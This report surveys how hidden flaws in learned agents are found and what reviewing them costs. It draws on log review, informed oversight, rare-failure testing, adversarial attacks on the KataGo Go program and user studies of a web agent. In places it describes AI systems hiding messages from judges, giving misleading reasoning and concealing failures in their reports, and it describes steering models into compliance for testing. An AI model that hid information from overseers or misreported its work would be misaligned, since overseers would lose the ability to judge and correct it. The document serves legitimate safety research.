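# Finding hidden flaws in learned agents, and what inspection costs

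## What a learned agent leaves for a reviewer to check

A learned agent is a computer system that acts over many steps and gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. It might steer a simulated car, fill a shopping basket on a website or repair a fault in a company's software. Most agents that businesses now use are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. The model is connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It receives information about the situation, produces an action, receives the result and repeats the process.

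After an agent finishes, someone has to decide whether its work is good enough to use, and that takes time. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) wrote in *TRAIL* that reading agents' logs by hand "does not scale" as the logs get longer and more numerous. They work at Patronus AI, which sells automated evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in this claim. But the worry is common, and if they are right, the need for review limits how much agents are worth commercially.

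In this report, a decision is one choice the agent makes on the way to a result, such as a click, an assumption, a line of code or a move in a game. The record is the stored sequence of actions, tool results and stated reasons from one run (researchers also call it a trace, a trajectory or a transcript). A hidden flaw is a fault that the reviewer's usual check does not reveal. Inspection cost is the time, money and expertise spent judging whether the work is acceptable. Accepting flawed work is a missed flaw, and rejecting work that was fine is a false alarm.

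### Why there is no faulty line to find

When an ordinary program prints the wrong total on an invoice, a programmer can run it again on the same input, get the same error, and step through the code to the line that adds the tax twice. Some bugs are harder to find this way, but the faulty line exists, and changing it fixes the fault. A trained network has no such line, only weights, which are often billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no single weight means "prefer the cheaper flight". A reviewer therefore has the weights (if the developer will share them), the records and the results to check.

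The records are the most readable of these. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a record holds the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took and what that action returned. The paper compares the record to the execution trace a programmer uses for debugging, but also lists ways the two cases differ. A conventional program often halts with an error message at the point of failure, while an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong answer. The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed anything. The bad decision may also come many steps before its consequences show.

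People who read the same record of a run do not always agree on where the agent went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently identified the step that caused each run to fail. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. For the category of error, it was only about 0.4 on both. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, reported better figures, from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. In both studies, a language model drafted labels before the humans started, so some of the agreement may come from the annotators having read the same draft.

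Even finished human labels can be poor. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) re-examined the *TRAIL* annotations and found overlapping error categories, related errors marked in inconsistent places, and written justifications that contradicted the passages they accompanied.

### Four ways for a flaw to hide

An agent can behave well in every situation its reviewers watch and still have a rare flaw, just as a car that stalls only on cold, wet mornings can start every time the mechanic tries it. Ruling out a rare failure by repeated testing takes far more trials than most people would guess.

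Other flaws are small but still change the result. A cook who misreads "teaspoon" of salt as "tablespoon" gets one step in thirty wrong and ruins the soup. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction at the first step, a mistake that goes unnoticed until the agent is stuck in an endless loop. The steps in between may make sense given the misunderstanding, which makes the mistake harder to see.

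Reviewers can easily miss a flaw that is plainly visible in an agent's record because the record is so long. Huo and colleagues report that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a novel, and that most of it is irrelevant to any given failure.

Finally, a plausible justification can hide a flaw. Suppose a plumber replaces a valve that worked and writes "corroded, replaced as a precaution" on the invoice. A customer who reads the invoice carefully will be more reassured than one who doesn't read it. Agents often produce text like this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its action, or in which its report concealed a failure. The paper also cites evidence that experienced developers treat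 an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

The best way to review depends on which of these problems the reviewer faces. Reading more of the record helps with volume but does almost nothing to find flaws that appear only in rare situations, since those situations probably aren't in the record. Reading more closely helps catch small slips, but it can backfire when a flaw comes with a good justification.

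### What 200 decisions add up to

If an agent makes 200 independent decisions in a run and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Nearly one run in five therefore contains a bad decision. At 99% per decision, only about 13% of runs have no errors. For 99% of runs to have no errors, the agent can make an error in only about one of every 20,000 decisions.

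Now add the reviewer. At 20 seconds per decision, reading all 200 takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. The obvious economy is to read a random tenth, which takes under seven minutes. But if the run contains a single bad decision, the sample includes it only one time in ten. The chance of catching one bad decision is simply the share of the record that the reviewer reads, so a 90% chance of catching it means reading 90% of the record. For the 99.9% agent, a reviewer who reads 20 decisions per run and corrects whatever is wrong brings the share of runs with a remaining fault down from about 18% to about 16.5%. That is not much of a safeguard. (Sampling is much better at estimating how often the agent errs across many runs, which is a different job.)

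The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. If errors cascade, as Huo and colleagues describe, they cluster, so for the same average error rate, more runs are clean and the bad runs contain more errors. This should help a reviewer who samples, because a bad run has more errors to find, but it helps less if the later steps follow correctly from the early mistake, since each then looks fine when read alone.

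"All 200 right" is also a stricter standard than most work needs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* gives the example of one formatting inconsistency in a long record, which is worth logging to spot patterns across runs but shouldn't count against a run whose logic it didn't affect.

The estimate of 20 seconds per decision, on the other hand, looks too low. Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with experience in software and log debugging label 148 records, at 30 to 40 minutes and $12.66 per record. Those records averaged about 13 spans each (a span is one logged operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool), so each span took two to three minutes. At that pace, 200 decisions would take a full working day or more. The comparison is rough, because a span can contain several decisions and the annotators had to classify each error as well as notice it. They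 found 841 errors, but that count doesn't show how often current agents fail, because the agents ran on models from early 2025 and the researchers added constraints to the software tasks to provoke mistakes. The reading time may still apply, since people don't read logs any faster now.

By the same calculation, reviewing a whole collection quickly becomes impractical. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 records with more than 63,000 steps. A single pass at 20 seconds a step would take 350 hours, and the study describes manual annotation alone as prohibitively expensive. Whether that much effort is worthwhile depends on how much the work would have taken without the agent.

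### When the judge sees everything and still cannot tell

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, described the problem of informed oversight. Reading more of the output, the remedy so far for a missed flaw, does not solve it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. One system acts, a human or another system scores the action, and training pushes the first system towards whatever scores well. This can produce good behaviour only if the judge can tell good actions from bad ones.

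A judge who is cleverer than the agent can still miss a hidden flaw. Christiano's example is plagiarism. Suppose a person grades a system that is being trained to write original novels. The system may be much less intelligent than the person, but it can copy an existing novel and disguise the wording enough to defeat a text search. The grader can read every word of the output, and she would see the copying at once if she compared it with the original, but she doesn't know which book the system used.

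Taylor and colleagues add a purer case, which they admit is less plausible. A system that draws pictures of cats encrypts a message and hides it in the least significant bits of the image, which would look random anyway. Without the recipient's private key, no judge, however intelligent, has an effective way to tell these pictures from pictures with no hidden message.

Informed oversight differs from scalable oversight, a related problem in which human feedback is expensive and the aim is to get more from a small amount of it. In informed oversight the feedback may be cheap, but the system is hard to judge because it is complex, possibly deceptive, and has information the judge lacks. Commercial agents raise both problems, and a buyer with an unlimited review budget would still face the problem of informed oversight.

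Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report with each action. A report on a novel the system wrote, for example, might list the books the novel draws on. Taylor and colleagues could not say what form such a report should take in general, because it would have to expose kinds of misconduct nobody had anticipated. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) also asks, in a footnote, why the report would be any more trustworthy than the novel.

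Another idea is to let the judge see the agent's thought process. According to *informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, this works only if the judge understands something about how the agent thinks. The stated reasons in a modern agent's record seem to help with this because they are in plain English, but the research that Mitchell and colleagues collect on misleading explanations is a reason to doubt that they are enough.

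*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by William Saunders, takes a different approach, borrowed from Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment. The judge has a library too large to search and can check each essay against only a few books, so the penalty for copying grows as the chance of detection shrinks. If a copied essay earns 1 point and the judge catches copying one time in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 points makes copying lose points on average. The scheme is neat and needs very little inspection, but it requires an agent that anticipates the penalty correctly and a decent estimate of how likely detection is. Saunders raises the problem of an agent that is unsure whether it is copying. It might avoid Shakespeare, because so many books about him exist that an accidental resemblance is likely, and write about an obscure blog post instead. It would also lean towards the offences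 that are hardest to catch. Because the scheme works by shaping behaviour in training, it doesn't help someone reviewing a single finished essay.

### Result, process and agent

A reviewer who examines only the plagiarised novel won't detect the plagiarism. Huo and colleagues' example of a bank that hands its loan approvals to an agent shows what else a reviewer can examine.

The bank can check the result by comparing the approval with what its rules or an experienced loan officer would have decided. A match establishes that one output meets one standard. This inspection usually takes the least work, and sometimes a program can do it without human judgement, which makes it an automatic check. Often, though, there is no single right answer to compare with. A correct result can also come from a bad process. *Annotrace* (2026) describes a run that counts as a success because it ends in the correct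 answer, although its steps include wasted searches and a verification that the evidence contradicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar run, with a correct answer and a purely procedural failure, among 96 that a language model annotated. The study set out to collect failed runs, so one in 96 doesn't estimate how often this happens.

To check the process, the bank reads the record to see, for example, whether the agent opened the applicant's income documents or guessed, and whether it sent personal data somewhere it shouldn't have. If the logging is complete, the bank can establish what the agent did on this occasion, including side effects that never show up in the answer, but not that the agent's stated reasons were the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone will not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise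 while the agent is working. But the evidence they survey is discouraging about supervision too, because users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

Neither inspection covers the next loan. To predict how the agent will handle it, the bank has to check the agent itself, for instance by feeding it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, or by having specialists examine the weights. Only this kind of inspection is aimed directly at behaviour nobody has seen yet, and its conclusions are only as reliable as the choice of situations or the methods for reading the weights. Software engineers have standard measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted equivalent for agents, so each team decides for itself when it has tested enough.

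The first cases are simulated drivers and Go programs, which researchers can rerun almost at will. The next are web assistants, code and software companies, where people do most of the checking. Large collections of records, AI reviewers and a model with a concealed objective follow. The cases end with mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof step by step.

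## Simulated agents and Go programs: finding and repairing rare failures

A simulated car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and the simulator detects every crash, so nobody has to check each run by hand. If a flaw is hard to find only because it is rare, a simulator is about the easiest place to find it. The obvious method is to run the agent in randomly chosen situations and count the failures, but even in a simulator, the number of runs needed becomes large sooner than one might expect.

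### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. After N trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, or equivalently N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, this rate is about 3/N. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

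If one trial fails, the upper bound rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the tester needs about 475,000 trials to make the same claim. Even an agent that fails once in 200,000 trials, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. If a person had to spend one minute checking each trial, 300,000 trials would take 5,000 hours.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so a thousand laps of nearly the same track count for much less than laps of a thousand different tracks. The trials must come from the same mix of situations that the agent will meet in use, because any number of clean laps on dry roads can't bound the crash rate in snow. The agent must stay the same throughout. The check must also detect every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N.

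Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that decides one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release the car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, the company needs about 300 million test miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is that low.

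### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to use far fewer trials. They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body that started in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below a set height. They trained five agents of each kind. The median driver crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, while the median humanoid fell only about once in 110,000.

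Training each humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran as many episodes of random testing as the developers used for training would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no fall. With 10,000 episodes, that chance is 91%, yet most people would take 10,000 episodes without a fall as a good sign.

The remedy was a failure predictor, a second network that estimates the chance that the agent will fail from a given starting condition (a track shape or a pose). The predictor needs examples of failure to learn from, and the finished humanoid almost never falls. Earlier versions of it had fallen much more often, and the team had logged the starting condition and outcome of each training episode. They trained the predictor on those logs, leaving out the very beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly. The predictor's inputs also included how far training had progressed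 and, where it applied, how much random noise the developers had added to the agent's actions.

This works if the finished agent fails in roughly the same places as its predecessors, only less often. Suppose an early driver crashes on one hairpin bend in ten and the finished driver on one in 10,000. A predictor trained mainly on the early driver will badly overestimate the danger of hairpins. That does little harm as long as it still ranks hairpins above gentle curves, because the tester uses the ranking to decide where to look.

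To find a failure, the team drew 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Scoring a pose takes almost no computation compared with simulating what happens next. The method is an early example of adversarial search, a usually automated search for situations in which an agent fails. In the median case, it found a crash after 5 episodes and a fall after 33, compared with 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. Random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to produce one fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

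### Getting an honest failure rate from a biased test

Finding a fall doesn't show how often the agent falls, and testing only the worst starting conditions will greatly exaggerate the rate. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects for this by weighting each result.

Suppose 1% of tracks contain a hairpin, and the driver crashes on one hairpin track in 1,000 and never anywhere else. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. If the tester chooses tracks so that half of them have hairpins, hairpin tracks become 50 times as common as in normal use. In 10,000 test drives there will be 5,000 hairpin tracks and about five crashes. Each crash counts as one-fiftieth of a crash, because the tester made it 50 times as likely. The total is then 0.1 crashes in 10,000 drives, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Random testing with the same number of drives would most likely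 have produced no crashes and no useful estimate.

Uesato and colleagues applied the same correction with the predictor in place of a simple category. They drew starting conditions at random and accepted each for testing with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The square root gives the least noisy estimate when the predictor is perfect. They counted each failure as 1 divided by its acceptance probability, averaged over all the tests, and multiplied the result by the average acceptance probability across ordinary starting conditions. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the procedure would equal the true failure rate. This holds even if the predictor is poor, as long as every starting condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being accepted.

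To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the driver needed 750 test episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, which reached the thousands for the humanoid. A good estimate requires the tester to sample all the ways the agent fails, not just the easiest one to trigger.

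The estimate becomes unreliable when the predictor overlooks one kind of failure. Suppose half of all crashes happen on wide, gentle curves, which the predictor rates as almost perfectly safe. The tester will rarely try these curves, so most estimates will be about half the true rate. Occasionally, a test will include a crash on a gentle curve, and its enormous weight will push the estimate far too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but a company that runs the test once will probably get one that is too low.

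The paper acknowledges this weakness and offers partial safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, which is the safer error. A tester can also run random trials alongside the guided ones and use the random result if it includes several failures, which takes at most twice as much testing as random trials alone. Neither safeguard helps if the finished agent has a rare failure completely unlike those of its predecessors.

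In practice, the tester also needs to set the starting conditions and know how often each occurs in use, and the simulator has to detect failures. The predictor needs the training logs, which a company that buys a finished agent usually won't have.

### Rare outputs of language models

The agents of 2018 were small by today's standards, but researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models. Language models have another source of rare failures. They pick each token at random from a list of likely continuations, so the same request can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time.

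Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the model that did best, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A separate language model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests.

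Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues had found weaker versions of their agent in the training logs, but Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations to push it away from refusing. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to have written it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

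Much rarer events are harder. Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their less safe model, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that getting those examples may mean solving the original problem first. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights using a training signal that shows when outputs are getting closer to the event, even if the event never occurs. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the work of adjusting the weights.

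That figure is impressive, but the events in this group were checkable properties of short texts, such as whether certain tokens appear, and the models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents. Long outputs are also a problem because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the altered model is off by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 20,000 after 1,000 tokens. The record of a long agent task can run to 100,000 tokens.

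Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building a second one. They use the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished answers are more likely to end in the rare event, and at intervals they shift effort towards those answers.

All three methods estimate the risk of a given request, but a company about to release a model will receive far more requests than it can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict from a small sample how risky the worst of those requests would be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they measured the probability that the model would show the unwanted behaviour, even when it was far too low for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. They then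 looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of requests, and extended that trend to larger numbers.

Suppose that the worst request in a hundred has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent drops by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will drop by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

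When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for the single worst request, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They also depended on requests after release being of the same kind as those in the test, which stops being true once somebody adapts requests to get round the model's refusals.

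Most of the later work tries to learn more from a limited amount of testing. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of how people will use a model loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to choose which lightly tested prompts deserve more trials. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts its risk more accurately. This would give the developer a better idea of the model's risk before release, though it wouldn't necessarily make the model safer.

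Jones and colleagues also discuss an alternative, which is to search directly for prompts that cause a failure. This search can find failures too rare ever to happen in normal use, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Rarity in normal use is a much weaker objection when the agent has an opponent who wants it to fail.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo and found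 a flaw that, as far as they could tell, none of these players had noticed.

The attacking program started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When planning ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which it could do on any position without access to the weights. A program that loses every game has little to learn from, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. As with the humanoid, weak versions of the agent helped researchers find failures in the strong one.

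The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves straight from its network without looking ahead. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in force. The team then manually added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

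They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best human players. Against the unrepaired version, it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

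Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), which is a great deal of computing to find one flaw. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%.

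KataGo's long record of wins against ordinary opponents shows how much the 3/N rule depends on the test conditions. We could conclude from those games that KataGo rarely loses to people who play normal Go, but we could not use them to put an upper limit on how often it loses to someone who tries to build a ring, because hardly anybody had played that way.

### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

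KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version with a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation of the same attack.

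Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, and tried two repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes small patches of the board and combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. If the old design caused the blindness to large rings, the new one might not have it.

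| Program under attack | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions the program examines per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
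| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stretched ring | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The attack on the vision transformer seems to take a lot of compute only because Tseng and colleagues trained that program for a short time. The program was weaker than KataGo, though it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker had never played against it but still won 2.5% of games, which makes it unlikely that the old network design alone causes the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that tries to form a ring.

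After the nine rounds, the final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few games in a hundred, and new attackers had more trouble against it when it searched deeply. But it had become weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it started from. It also lost to attacks that used rings of slightly different shapes. These attacks all look much alike to a human player, and the defence is simply to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach this to a novice. KataGo had seen many examples, but it had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they had in common.

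The "gift" attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then prevented it from taking a stone back. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, but it showed that KataGo's remaining flaws were not limited to rings.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on a later version, or a defence that has withstood such an attack. Wu's training against known attacks may have made the current program harder to beat, but results against old attackers wouldn't show that.

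### Paying for the search again

Retraining a network can affect more of an agent's behaviour than correcting a faulty line of code, because it changes the weights that produce all of that behaviour. The 300,000 clean trials from before the repair tested the old weights, so a tester who wants the same statistical assurance about the retrained agent needs another 300,000. After five repairs, she will have needed 1.8 million, including the original 300,000.

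More training may not make an agent steadily more reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training and found that reliability went up and down, and that the final version was not the most reliable. Random testing was little help in choosing between them, because 36 of the 50 never fell in a test that used more episodes than training had.

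Rerunning old failures takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can't replace a new search. Uesato and colleagues tested the humanoids this way, starting each fully trained agent from the poses that had made it fall during training. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of those poses but still fell from others. KataGo's clean result in May 2023 had the same weakness, since it came from games against an attacker that the developer had trained the program to resist.

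A new search can take less compute than the first. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into the earlier attacker on which it was built, and adapting it took only about 300. However, an attacker that starts from an old attack tends to find something similar. For the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues deliberately went back to an early attacker that had not yet learned about rings, and training it from there took about 1,700 GPU-days. A company on a tight budget will be tempted to run the smaller search, which will mostly reveal flaws similar to the one it has just repaired.

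In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because if attacks could be found with less computing, developers could train against many more of them, and a large enough collection might eventually cover the whole class. They have not shown that this works.

How much effort a developer should put into finding and repairing rare flaws depends partly on who will use the agent. Someone who uses KataGo to review weekend games can ignore the ring flaw, since no opponent is steering the game towards it. An agent that handles money or reads messages from strangers is at greater risk, because one person who finds a flaw can use it repeatedly and tell others.

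Even a developer who runs a new search after every repair can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that the repair worked. The stretched-ring attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the repaired KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training stopped helping the attacker. Another ring attacker won 59% at the same setting, but a tester who had tried only the stretched-ring attack could reasonably have passed the program.

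## A web assistant whose users check its work

A browsing agent's mistakes come with no automatic signal, unlike a crash in a simulator or a loss in Go. If the agent uses the wrong ticket price in a sum, the total looks no different from a correct one, and the user has to decide whether to believe it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people make that decision. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and the agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. As it works, it records its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The team ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

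The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) in the second study and on GPT-5 (2025) in the third. Both models are now old, so the studies are a poor guide to how often current agents make mistakes. They are better evidence of what people notice when an agent does make a mistake.

### The aquarium question

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might if they left an agent working and came back later. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits a year.

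The task clearly requires finding the price of the passes, adding up the cost of four visits, and subtracting. Participants could edit the plan and try again, but ten of the twelve completed attempts still ended in a wrong answer.

The agent's most common fault was estimating the price of the child's ticket, which it did in six cases when it couldn't find the price. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by the day of the visit. Three participants noticed this, and between them they wanted the average price, the highest price and weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment, but the agent failed to get resident prices for either of them.

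These assumptions are small, but the answer is sensitive to them. If the two-year-old gets in free, the family needs 12 day tickets a year, so a difference of $5 per ticket changes the answer by $60. When the researchers later asked the same question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the entire saving was $61.

The agent was inconsistent about residency. It treated the family as visitors on the aquarium's website, which had a box for residents to tick, but as residents on the children's museum's website, which listed all its prices on one page. A user who had learned the agent's assumption from one task would have been wrong about the next.

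The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, according to the record, the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained two. The participant read the record and believed it, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and three had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't investigate. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

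### Three shorter displays

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the team designed three summaries of it and compared them in the second study. Each participant judged whether finished answers were correct and could still consult the full record. The researchers made all the summaries by hand.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed requirements and assumptions, mostly without regard to the order of events. It showed whether the agent had met each requirement, such as searching only Fridays when the user wants a Friday train fare. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership for a family that won't bring guests.

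| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 min 7 s | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 4 min 54 s | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 9 min 2 s | 100% |

The specification display did best, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each display had its own questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so one easy question could account for much of the difference. People who used the specification also went back to the full record more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), which may explain some of their extra accuracy as well as their extra time.

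Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them to do themselves, and the average was between seven and eight minutes. Reviewing the agent's answer took about six and a half minutes with the flowchart or the citations and almost nine with the specification. Participants were thinking aloud as they reviewed, which slowed them down, and the longest estimate they could choose was "10+" minutes. Even so, if checking an answer takes about as long as finding it, the agent saves the user little time.

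### Why a sensible process persuades people

Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Comparing the agent's steps with one's own plan is a good way to find a missing step. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant caught the agent's error because none of its steps involved reading the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children.

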